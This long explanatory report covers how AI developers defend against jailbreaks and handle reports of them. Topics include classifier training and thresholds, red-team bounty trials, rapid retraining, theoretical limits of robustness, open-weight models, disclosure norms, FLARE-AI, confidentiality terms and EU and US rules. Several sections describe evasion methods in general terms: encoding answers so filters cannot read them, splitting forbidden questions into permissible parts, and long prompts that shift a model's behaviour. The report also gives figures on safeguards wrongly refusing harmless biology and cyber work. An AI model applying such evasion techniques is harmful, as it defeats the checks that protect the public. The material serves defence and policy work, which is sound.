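Adding a sentence to the system prompt is quick but hard to rely on. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a similar defence in *Rapid Response*. They had a language model write and revise a passage to add to each user's prompt until it neutralised a known attack without spoiling similar harmless requests. This reduced the attacks' success, sometimes more on new variants than on the originals, but retraining a classifier worked better. Because the added text is present in every conversation, testers also have to look for side effects on subjects unrelated to the jailbreak.

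Retraining can change the model's behaviour most. OpenAI tested its models, without their other safeguards, on a fixed set of jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of those seeking high-risk biological help and 59.0% of those seeking cyber help. Astra, which had received new robustness training, refused 97.3% of the biological prompts and 91.5% of the cyber prompts. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had used attacking models to write test prompts that would beat its earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra had learned to refuse more than the attacks in that data.

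The improvement came with more wrongful refusals in biology, where the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2% in OpenAI's own test. SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra with safeguards on. The safeguards blocked 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also let through fewer harmless ones (95.3%, down from 99%). OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals across all subjects combined, so the increase seems to have affected biologists but not other users.

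A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. To find regressions, staff keep one list of past jailbreaks and another of harmless requests, and rerun both after every change. They should leave some of the jailbreaks out of training, or the test will only measure whether the model has memorized them. OpenAI reran its old jailbreaks against Astra and found no material regressions, but it found more jailbreaks when it searched for new techniques, and then had to mitigate them. Passing a regression test is therefore a minimum requirement, and gives little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

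### How a classifier learns what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains the classifiers that read requests and answers. Staff first write a constitution, a list of rules naming the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the list might block advice on purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of school chemistry. A model that has not been trained to refuse then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Software produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques, and another model generates more attacks. Finally, staff add ordinary harmless text and train a language model to distinguish content that should be blocked from content that should be allowed.

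The input classifier judges a request before the model answers it. The output classifier reads the answer as it appears and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = λ × N + Σ B(y, pₖ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the estimate after k tokens. B is the sum, over every token, of a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. N is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which preserves the classifier's ability to model language, and λ sets the weight of N. If an estimate passes a chosen threshold, the software stops the answer. It can't take back words the user has already seen, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early.

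A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers and more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on a public collection of longer conversations by at most half a percentage point. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how many harmless requests a company is willing to block.

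Staff can move the threshold without retraining anything, which is useful in an emergency. Teaching the classifier a finer distinction takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that took several weeks. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still blocked harmful requests and dual-use research. The classifier that Anthropic added after the Fable 5 dispute took less than three weeks, but it only had to block one technique.

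### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a model one million requests, 100 of them harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. It stops 95 harmful requests, misses five, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 54 blocked requests is harmful, even though the classifier classifies 99.5% of all requests correctly.

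This is because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Moving the threshold changes the numbers but does not remove the problem, as these further invented figures show.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Middle | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one stops four more harmful requests but also blocks 45,000 more harmless ones. That would be absurd if the harmful requests were only for swearing, but a company might reasonably accept it if each of the four could help someone start an epidemic.

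The example also shows why a single block is weak grounds for suspending anyone. If each request came from a different person, suspending everyone blocked at the middle threshold would suspend about 5,000 innocent customers and 95 guilty ones. Repeated blocks are better evidence, and acting on them makes the classifier more effective. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, someone with 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer suspends the account after three blocks, the chance falls to 14% until the attacker opens another account.

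### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that would do little harm. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At the end of June, it judged that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had stayed within the margin or just beyond it.

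Blocking requests to limit jailbreaks mainly burdens people who protect computers. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders want the help. The low-risk group includes scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic doesn't consider these requests very worrying but still blocks a large fraction of them. It also expects some false alarms in the benign group, which includes debugging and studying logs after an attack.

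Outside the margin, Anthropic aims to block everything in the high-risk group, including penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic can't yet distinguish hired testers from attackers well enough to allow only the testers.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme relaxes Astra's cyber safeguards for defenders the company has vetted. OpenAI reports that with ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to demonstrate how to exploit a vulnerability, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind security teams run on their own employers, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The safeguards are meant to restrict criminals this much, but they restrict a small company's only technician equally until OpenAI approves that person. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than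 the company ultimately wants, and could interrupt long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. The August update cut these diversions by about 85%, so people can now ask Fable 5 to explain a blood test. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic admits that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug development.

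Blocking a wide margin of harmless requests also makes jailbreak reports harder to interpret. The more of these requests a developer blocks, the more reports it will get of techniques that unlock only harmless help, and to an outsider each one looks like a failed safeguard. Staff should therefore record both whether the technique got past the classifier and whether it reached anything the developer considers dangerous.

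### What trials of classifiers found

For the main trial in their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a technique that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

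None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine had answers to more than six, but when the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five. One report had at first seemed to succeed completely because a bug in the surrounding software let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. That bug was in code that could be patched, and more classifier training would not have fixed it.

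The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block questions about chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Its refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher, and it needed 23.7% more computation. However, people had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this version, and a prepared set of attacks can't adapt to a new defence as a person would.

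The 2026 successor comes closer to combining the two tests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that works in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity at almost no cost, checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. That classifier reads the answer together with the request, and the system combines the scores:

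final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Requests flagged by the probe only get a second check, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The system ran on real traffic for a month, without affecting users, and flagged 0.05% of requests. At that rate it would block about 500 of the million requests in the invented example. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' earlier single classifier, which read requests and answers together.

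People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, meaning a technique that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No technique got answers to all eight. Testing of the researchers' version of the older design had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.005 for the new system.

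A single weakness is very little evidence on which to judge this apparently large improvement. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between trials. The reductions in computation and false alarms are much better established than the gain in security. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

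### Blocking a whole class from a few examples

Since some jailbreaks will get through, a developer also needs to respond quickly to each new one. Peng and colleagues tested how much a single example could help. They tried six known jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two small open models, with a separate classifier checking the requests. For each strategy, they gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it write about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests.

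Retraining the classifier on imitations of known jailbreaks made attacks that used the same strategies more than 240 times less likely to succeed. Variants that the classifier had not seen became more than 15 times less likely to succeed. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests. Writing more imitations helped a great deal, which is encouraging because they are easy to produce.

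These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that repairs can be quick. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting until something worked. The method also depends on the developer finding out about the jailbreak. If a criminal keeps a technique private and monitoring misses it, the developer has no example to imitate.

### How long expert testers need

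The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models by trying to break their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records universal jailbreaks in every system AISI had tested, but the time needed to break the safeguards had grown. Using a publicly known technique, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse. For a model released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new technique. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

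These hours don't directly estimate how long a criminal would need. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring systems. It also turned off some defences so that testers could study the others separately. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic also provided non-public tools and details. An outsider would have none of this help and might lose several accounts in the process. But once someone publishes a technique, the next person needs only the time it takes to copy it.

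Protection also varies by kind of harm. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work companies put into each defence. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models become more capable.

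Testers could still jailbreak models in 2026. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. That version deserves less confidence than one that outside testers have tried and failed to break.

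AISI also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, according to the news site Forkast. FAR.AI had found none in the same model when it tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. Both results can be right, because a skilled person who studies one system for hours can find jailbreaks that a random search misses. A report that no universal jailbreak was found therefore means little unless the tester states who looked, for how long and with what access.

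The same caution applies to Astra. OpenAI reports that four private testing companies, which could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the task well. That is a sensible definition of a serious jailbreak, but the result doesn't rule out lesser ones. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

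### What the impossibility arguments prove

Anthropic likewise says it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust. Two theoretical papers from 2023 present arguments for this, one about the model and the other about filters around it.

Wolf and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. They assume that training can shrink the bad part's share but never reduces it to zero. They also assume that a prompt can contain text which the bad part would be more likely to produce than the good part, so that each added sentence shifts the mixture towards bad behaviour. In simplified form, if the bad part starts with a share α and each sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by r, then after n sentences the odds are

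rⁿ × α / (1 − α)

If, for illustration, α is one in a million and r is 2, bad behaviour becomes the more likely outcome after 20 sentences. Under these assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated.

Several defences remain possible despite the proof. The smaller the bad part's share, the longer the prompt must be, and a developer can limit prompt length. The proof covers only the model, so a developer can still use a separate classifier or suspend an account partway through an attack. It also doesn't apply if the model never had the dangerous knowledge. Finally, the proof shows that a prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

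In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can always recognise forbidden meaning, because a capable model could follow a user's instructions to answer in a code that the filter can't read. A user could also ask several permissible questions and combine the answers into something forbidden. The first attack works only if the model can use the code well, and the second only if the user knows which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, which novices often don't. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and borrow methods from that field. One such method is controlling who may use a model, which doesn't depend on understanding every sentence.

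Disguising a request or an answer can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion techniques on Claude Opus 4, which normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one technique and 49% with the other. Stronger models lose less accuracy, and the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce it even less.

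Both papers give good reason to distrust any company that promises a jailbreak-proof model. Software companies can't promise perfect code either, but they still issue patches. Neither paper is a reason to stop fixing jailbreaks, because neither addresses how much time, money or skill it will take to find the next one.

### Models that anyone can download

Every response described so far depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it privately. The developer then has no account to suspend and can't see the requests. A user can delete the system prompt and switch off any classifier that came with the download. AISI reports that basic techniques also cheaply remove the refusals a model learned in training.

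The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies people already have. Makers of other downloadable software have a similar problem, but a company running vulnerable software usually wants the patch because it is the likely victim, whereas someone using a model to plan an attack has good reason to keep the old version.

Companies that offer a downloaded model to their customers can still protect that service. A hospital, for example, could add a classifier to its assistant and suspend staff who misuse it. But each operator has to do this separately, and these measures don't affect copies that people run on their own computers.

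The safeguards most likely to keep working after a model is published are those that keep dangerous knowledge out of it. AISI cites early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can do this while preserving useful abilities, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method can be. Developers have to do most of their testing before release, because a jailbreak found later will keep working on every copy.

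Strong safeguards on closed models can still give defenders time. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few closed models have today will probably become available elsewhere. Until then, defenders can use the best models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, if the safeguards don't block this work.

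## Telling other developers, authorities and the public

After a developer blocks a jailbreak of its own model, the same technique may still work on competitors' models. Someone has to decide who else to tell, and the usual procedure for reporting software vulnerabilities offers only partial guidance.

### Coordinated disclosure of software faults

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a fault reports it privately to the company responsible, then waits for a patch before publishing the details. This waiting period, called an embargo, traditionally lasts a few months, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and researchers can still share the finding privately with other affected parties. If a fault affects several companies, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact them all and arrange when to publish.

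Suppose a researcher finds that a program for running online shops leaks customers' addresses. She tells its maker in March, the maker releases a patch in April, and she publishes her findings a week later. Publication helps attackers, but shopkeepers also learn from it why they need to install the patch. Setting a deadline for publication gives the maker a reason not to ignore her. Earlier research reviewed in *FLARE-AI* found that outside disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches.

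Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets deadlines for faults the company finds in other people's software. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity faults and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out, unless it has a compelling security reason to do otherwise.

This arrangement suits jailbreaks less well because one technique may work on several companies' models, as both jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April 2025 note did. Telling only one company then leaves the others exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, therefore describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs.

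Publishing a jailbreak helps defenders less than publishing a software vulnerability does, because a chatbot's users have no patch to install. The published prompt mainly helps people who want the forbidden output, along with any developer who hadn't heard of it. Publication can also raise the jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale, which is based partly on how easily attackers can find the technique.

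It may also never be possible to call the jailbreak fixed. A classifier can block nearly every use of a known technique and still miss a new variant, and people may never update their private copies of a downloadable model. An embargo that lasts "until it is fixed" might therefore never end. It would be better to agree on a publication date, and to publish earlier if the technique fails in a set number of new attempts.

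### Whom to tell, how long to wait and what to publish

The developer of the affected model should normally hear about a jailbreak first, because it can restrict access and update its classifiers. Developers of other models that the technique works on should hear at the same time or soon afterwards. If the technique gives real help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, government agencies need to know. Companies that have built products on the model may also need a warning so they can add their own safeguards.

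How long to wait before disclosure depends on the repair. Thirty days would often be enough to update a classifier but not to retrain a model. If attackers are already using the technique, secrecy protects fewer people and other developers need the details at once. *FLARE-AI* cites organisations that receive reports as saying they need to know whether the reporter has already published or is about to. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's collected this information.

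A researcher also doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. For a jailbreak that could cause serious harm, these are reasonable defaults:

| Material | Who could use it | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Anyone who wants to do the harm | Never publicly |
| Exact prompts | Attackers, and developers who need to test a repair | Privately, to affected developers |
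| General description of the technique | Researchers, developers and skilled attackers | After the embargo, if close variants mostly fail |
| Summary of the models, dates, type of harm and company's response | Customers, officials and the public | After the embargo, even without a complete fix |

A prompt that only makes a chatbot swear needs none of this care.

### FLARE-AI and its survey

Filling in the forms to send a report to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They released FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026 so that people could write one report and send it to everyone who needs it.

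Their team first compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. *FLARE-AI* groups the shortcomings into five design problems:

1. Reporters struggle to find the right channel or learn what will happen to their report. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations.
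2. Each system accepts different kinds of problem and sorts them into different categories, so a report written for one may not suit another.
3. The forms range from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53 on MITRE ATLAS's. Short forms are easier to complete but often omit details that developers need.
4. Recipients rarely pass reports on. The team found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both.
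5. Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen worked at universities, nine worked at AI developers, and the rest came from groups such as incident databases, bug bounty platforms and security coordinators. Security researchers also tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. The team settled on six required fields and a longer option with up to 30.

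The process has eight steps. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A newly found jailbreak would usually be open to misuse but wouldn't yet have caused harm or involve such material. The form then shows only the relevant questions about the system, the flaw and its possible effects, and suggests policies the flaw may violate and organisations to notify. Finally, the reporter downloads a machine-readable file and chooses the recipients. The service doesn't store the report by default, which is a sensible precaution if it contains a working jailbreak.

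The paper describes automatic delivery of reports to dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but at launch Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre said only a few organisations had agreed to receive them directly. For the others, the demo produced a file and a list of places to send it. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but this doesn't mean their companies accept reports through the service. Anyone reporting an urgent jailbreak should also contact the developer directly.

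CERT/CC, one of the connected recipients, gets reports through VINCE, the platform it already uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University says that its AI Security Incident Response Team helps review them. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads that team and advised the project, points out that someone who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors' models have it too. CERT/CC can check this and contact the vendors, which is probably the most useful part of the arrangement for jailbreaks. But it can't make a company respond, and six of the seven vendors listed in its April 2025 note gave no statement.

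It is too early to say whether FLARE-AI works. Its creators list its effect on the number of reports and the speed of triage as subjects for future research. They also consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

### What the UK agencies advise

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, which discusses bounty and disclosure programmes for jailbreaks from the developer's side. It uses "safeguard bypass" for what most people call a jailbreak.

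Their advice begins before any programme opens. As Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, reports, a developer first needs mature security management and a working disclosure process, or staff may mishandle the reports that arrive. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three further principles:

- The scope should be clear enough for participants to know what counts as success.
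- The developer should finish its internal reviews and deal with the weaknesses they reveal before launch.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing.

Unique identifiers could be especially useful for jailbreaks, because staff may need to find one conversation among millions. The agencies also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

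These principles draw on the NCSC's toolkit for ordinary vulnerabilities and on the institute's experience of testing safeguards and judging a public contest to attack AI agents. They are sound but fairly basic, and the agencies left harder questions to further research, including how public a programme should be, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how companies could jointly handle an attack that works on several models.

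### What the confidentiality agreements forbid

The bounties that pay most for jailbreaks also impose the most secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's biological programme may say that it exists and that they are in it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreak ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, details of the models and classifiers, or other participants' names. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign, a confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

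Anthropic is more open about other faults. In its security bounty rules, it supports publication once it has agreed to the timing, and promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has similar terms and doesn't require a confidentiality agreement.

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Biological test questions can themselves be dangerous, and details of a classifier help people evade it. Even a "resolved" prompt may work again with slight changes, or on a different model. But these reasons don't justify hiding that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company took until June to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from looser rules, but they are right to argue that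 such broad agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public.

The agreements can also prevent researchers from warning other developers. Suppose a researcher submits a jailbreak to Anthropic's biological programme, then finds that it also works on Grok. On a plain reading of the terms, she would need Anthropic's consent before telling SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more cautious and call the position legally ambiguous, but even ambiguity could discourage someone who has signed a contract.

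Some people may refuse to sign such an agreement. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would accept one to tell an organisation about its own faults, possibly without being paid. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News mostly criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 campaign, and one wrote that the work suited them but the agreement was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away. Those who stay away can still publish their jailbreaks on X, which is worse for the developer than a report with fewer conditions.

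Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak was fixed or a set period had passed, and could notify governments and other affected developers. This is a good compromise, and the set period is essential because a developer could otherwise delay declaring the jailbreak fixed.

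### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent "clearinghouse" to handle reports for the whole industry. It would check reporters' identities, accept jailbreaks all year and grade them on one scale with help from outside specialists. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish and would pay them a reward funded by the developers. It would also publish figures on how often people jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix.

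This would address several complaints. The company with the faulty model would no longer grade the report, and the researcher wouldn't need its permission to warn competitors. Outsiders could use the published figures to compare developers, but they would need to read them carefully, because a company that attracts more testers will probably receive more reports.

The main danger is that the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks, some useful for building weapons. *FLARE-AI* acknowledges that a central store of flaws could attract attackers, and its creators reduced the risk by not keeping reports. A clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and tests repairs could hardly do the same. It would also rely on money and cooperation from the companies it judges.

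The Frontier Model Forum has already brokered an agreement that lets member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks and mitigations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. That would be easier than setting up a new institution, but outside researchers would still have to report to individual companies.

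### The researcher's legal position

People who find jailbreaks have often broken the developer's usage policy, because such policies forbid attempts to get harmful output. The company can close their accounts, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the implied threat of a ban discourages independent safety research. Researchers may also fear a lawsuit or a criminal charge.

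Security researchers partly rely on safe harbours, which are public promises by companies to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* explains that organisations need to make these promises because the law is unclear.

Promises not to sue researchers don't always cover jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) includes a safe harbour for technical vulnerabilities but excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with their answers. Anthropic would have little to gain from suing someone who reported a jailbreak to the email address it provides for that purpose, but a cautious university lawyer would want the protection in writing.

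The US Justice Department made a similar promise in 2022, when it announced that it would no longer bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, as saying that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Testing whether a chatbot will give dangerous medical advice may not count as security research.

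HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised work. These commitments cover much of what a jailbreak researcher needs, but adoption is voluntary and they apply only to AI systems the company owns or controls. Anthropic runs its bounties on HackerOne's platform, but the rules of its security bounty from May 2026 set out its own safe harbour and don't mention HackerOne's.

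A developer also can't authorise an attack on somebody else's computer. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. A researcher who wants to demonstrate a cyber jailbreak should therefore use her own isolated machines.

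### Evidence that is illegal to keep

Reporters normally save the output as evidence, but doing so can be a crime if it shows child sexual abuse. Possessing or submitting such material may be illegal even if a model generated it. *FLARE-AI* treats these as strict-liability cases, in which a person can break the law even if they only want to report the fault.

Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this material in its form, although Google's bounty programme directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content. If a reporter answers yes to FLARE-AI's question about such material, the system stops the normal submission and points them to the appropriate authorities.

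This changes the usual advice about confirming a jailbreak. A tester who suspects that an image model could produce such material should not generate any to confirm it. If an image appears unexpectedly, the safest course is to stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and ask the authorities how to report it and what to do about anything already stored on the computer.

The developer may also face legal trouble. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, an EU ban applies from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The guide is unclear on whether the ban covers a system that produces such images only when jailbroken.

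### What the authorities require

The EU's incident-reporting rules apply to harm, so finding a jailbreak doesn't trigger them by itself. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that on 4 November 2025 the Commission issued a form for these reports.

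A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can comply. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies that sign it commit to tracking, documenting and correcting serious incidents and to reporting them "without undue delay". The code also sets specific deadlines, for example when a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure or the company reasonably suspects that it has (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

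If criminals jailbreak a model and use it to shut down a power station, the developer would probably have to report the incident. If a researcher finds the same jailbreak first and reports it privately, the developer wouldn't have to report it as an incident, however dangerous the technique is. The AI Office might still learn of it, because companies that sign the code must send the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release.

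The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, including by demanding information and recalling models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Article 73 of the Act contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover the duty for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect in July 2026, have delayed the main rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. Article 73 will probably have little practical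 effect on jailbreaks before those dates.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments also give the AI Office sole authority over AI systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, and that the office will receive serious incident reports about them. That should cover a chatbot such as ChatGPT, so its developer would deal with one regulator instead of several national ones.

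The US has a clearinghouse, but it handles software vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to set it up with other agencies, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Its job is to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE and said it had already begun receiving and prioritising vulnerabilities from across industries.

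The Federal Register text of the order doesn't mention jailbreaks or require anyone to report one. If someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find a serious fault in hospital software, only the fault would belong in GOLD EAGLE. Carnegie Mellon University expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to become part of the federal reporting chain. That could eventually allow people to report jailbreaks through it.
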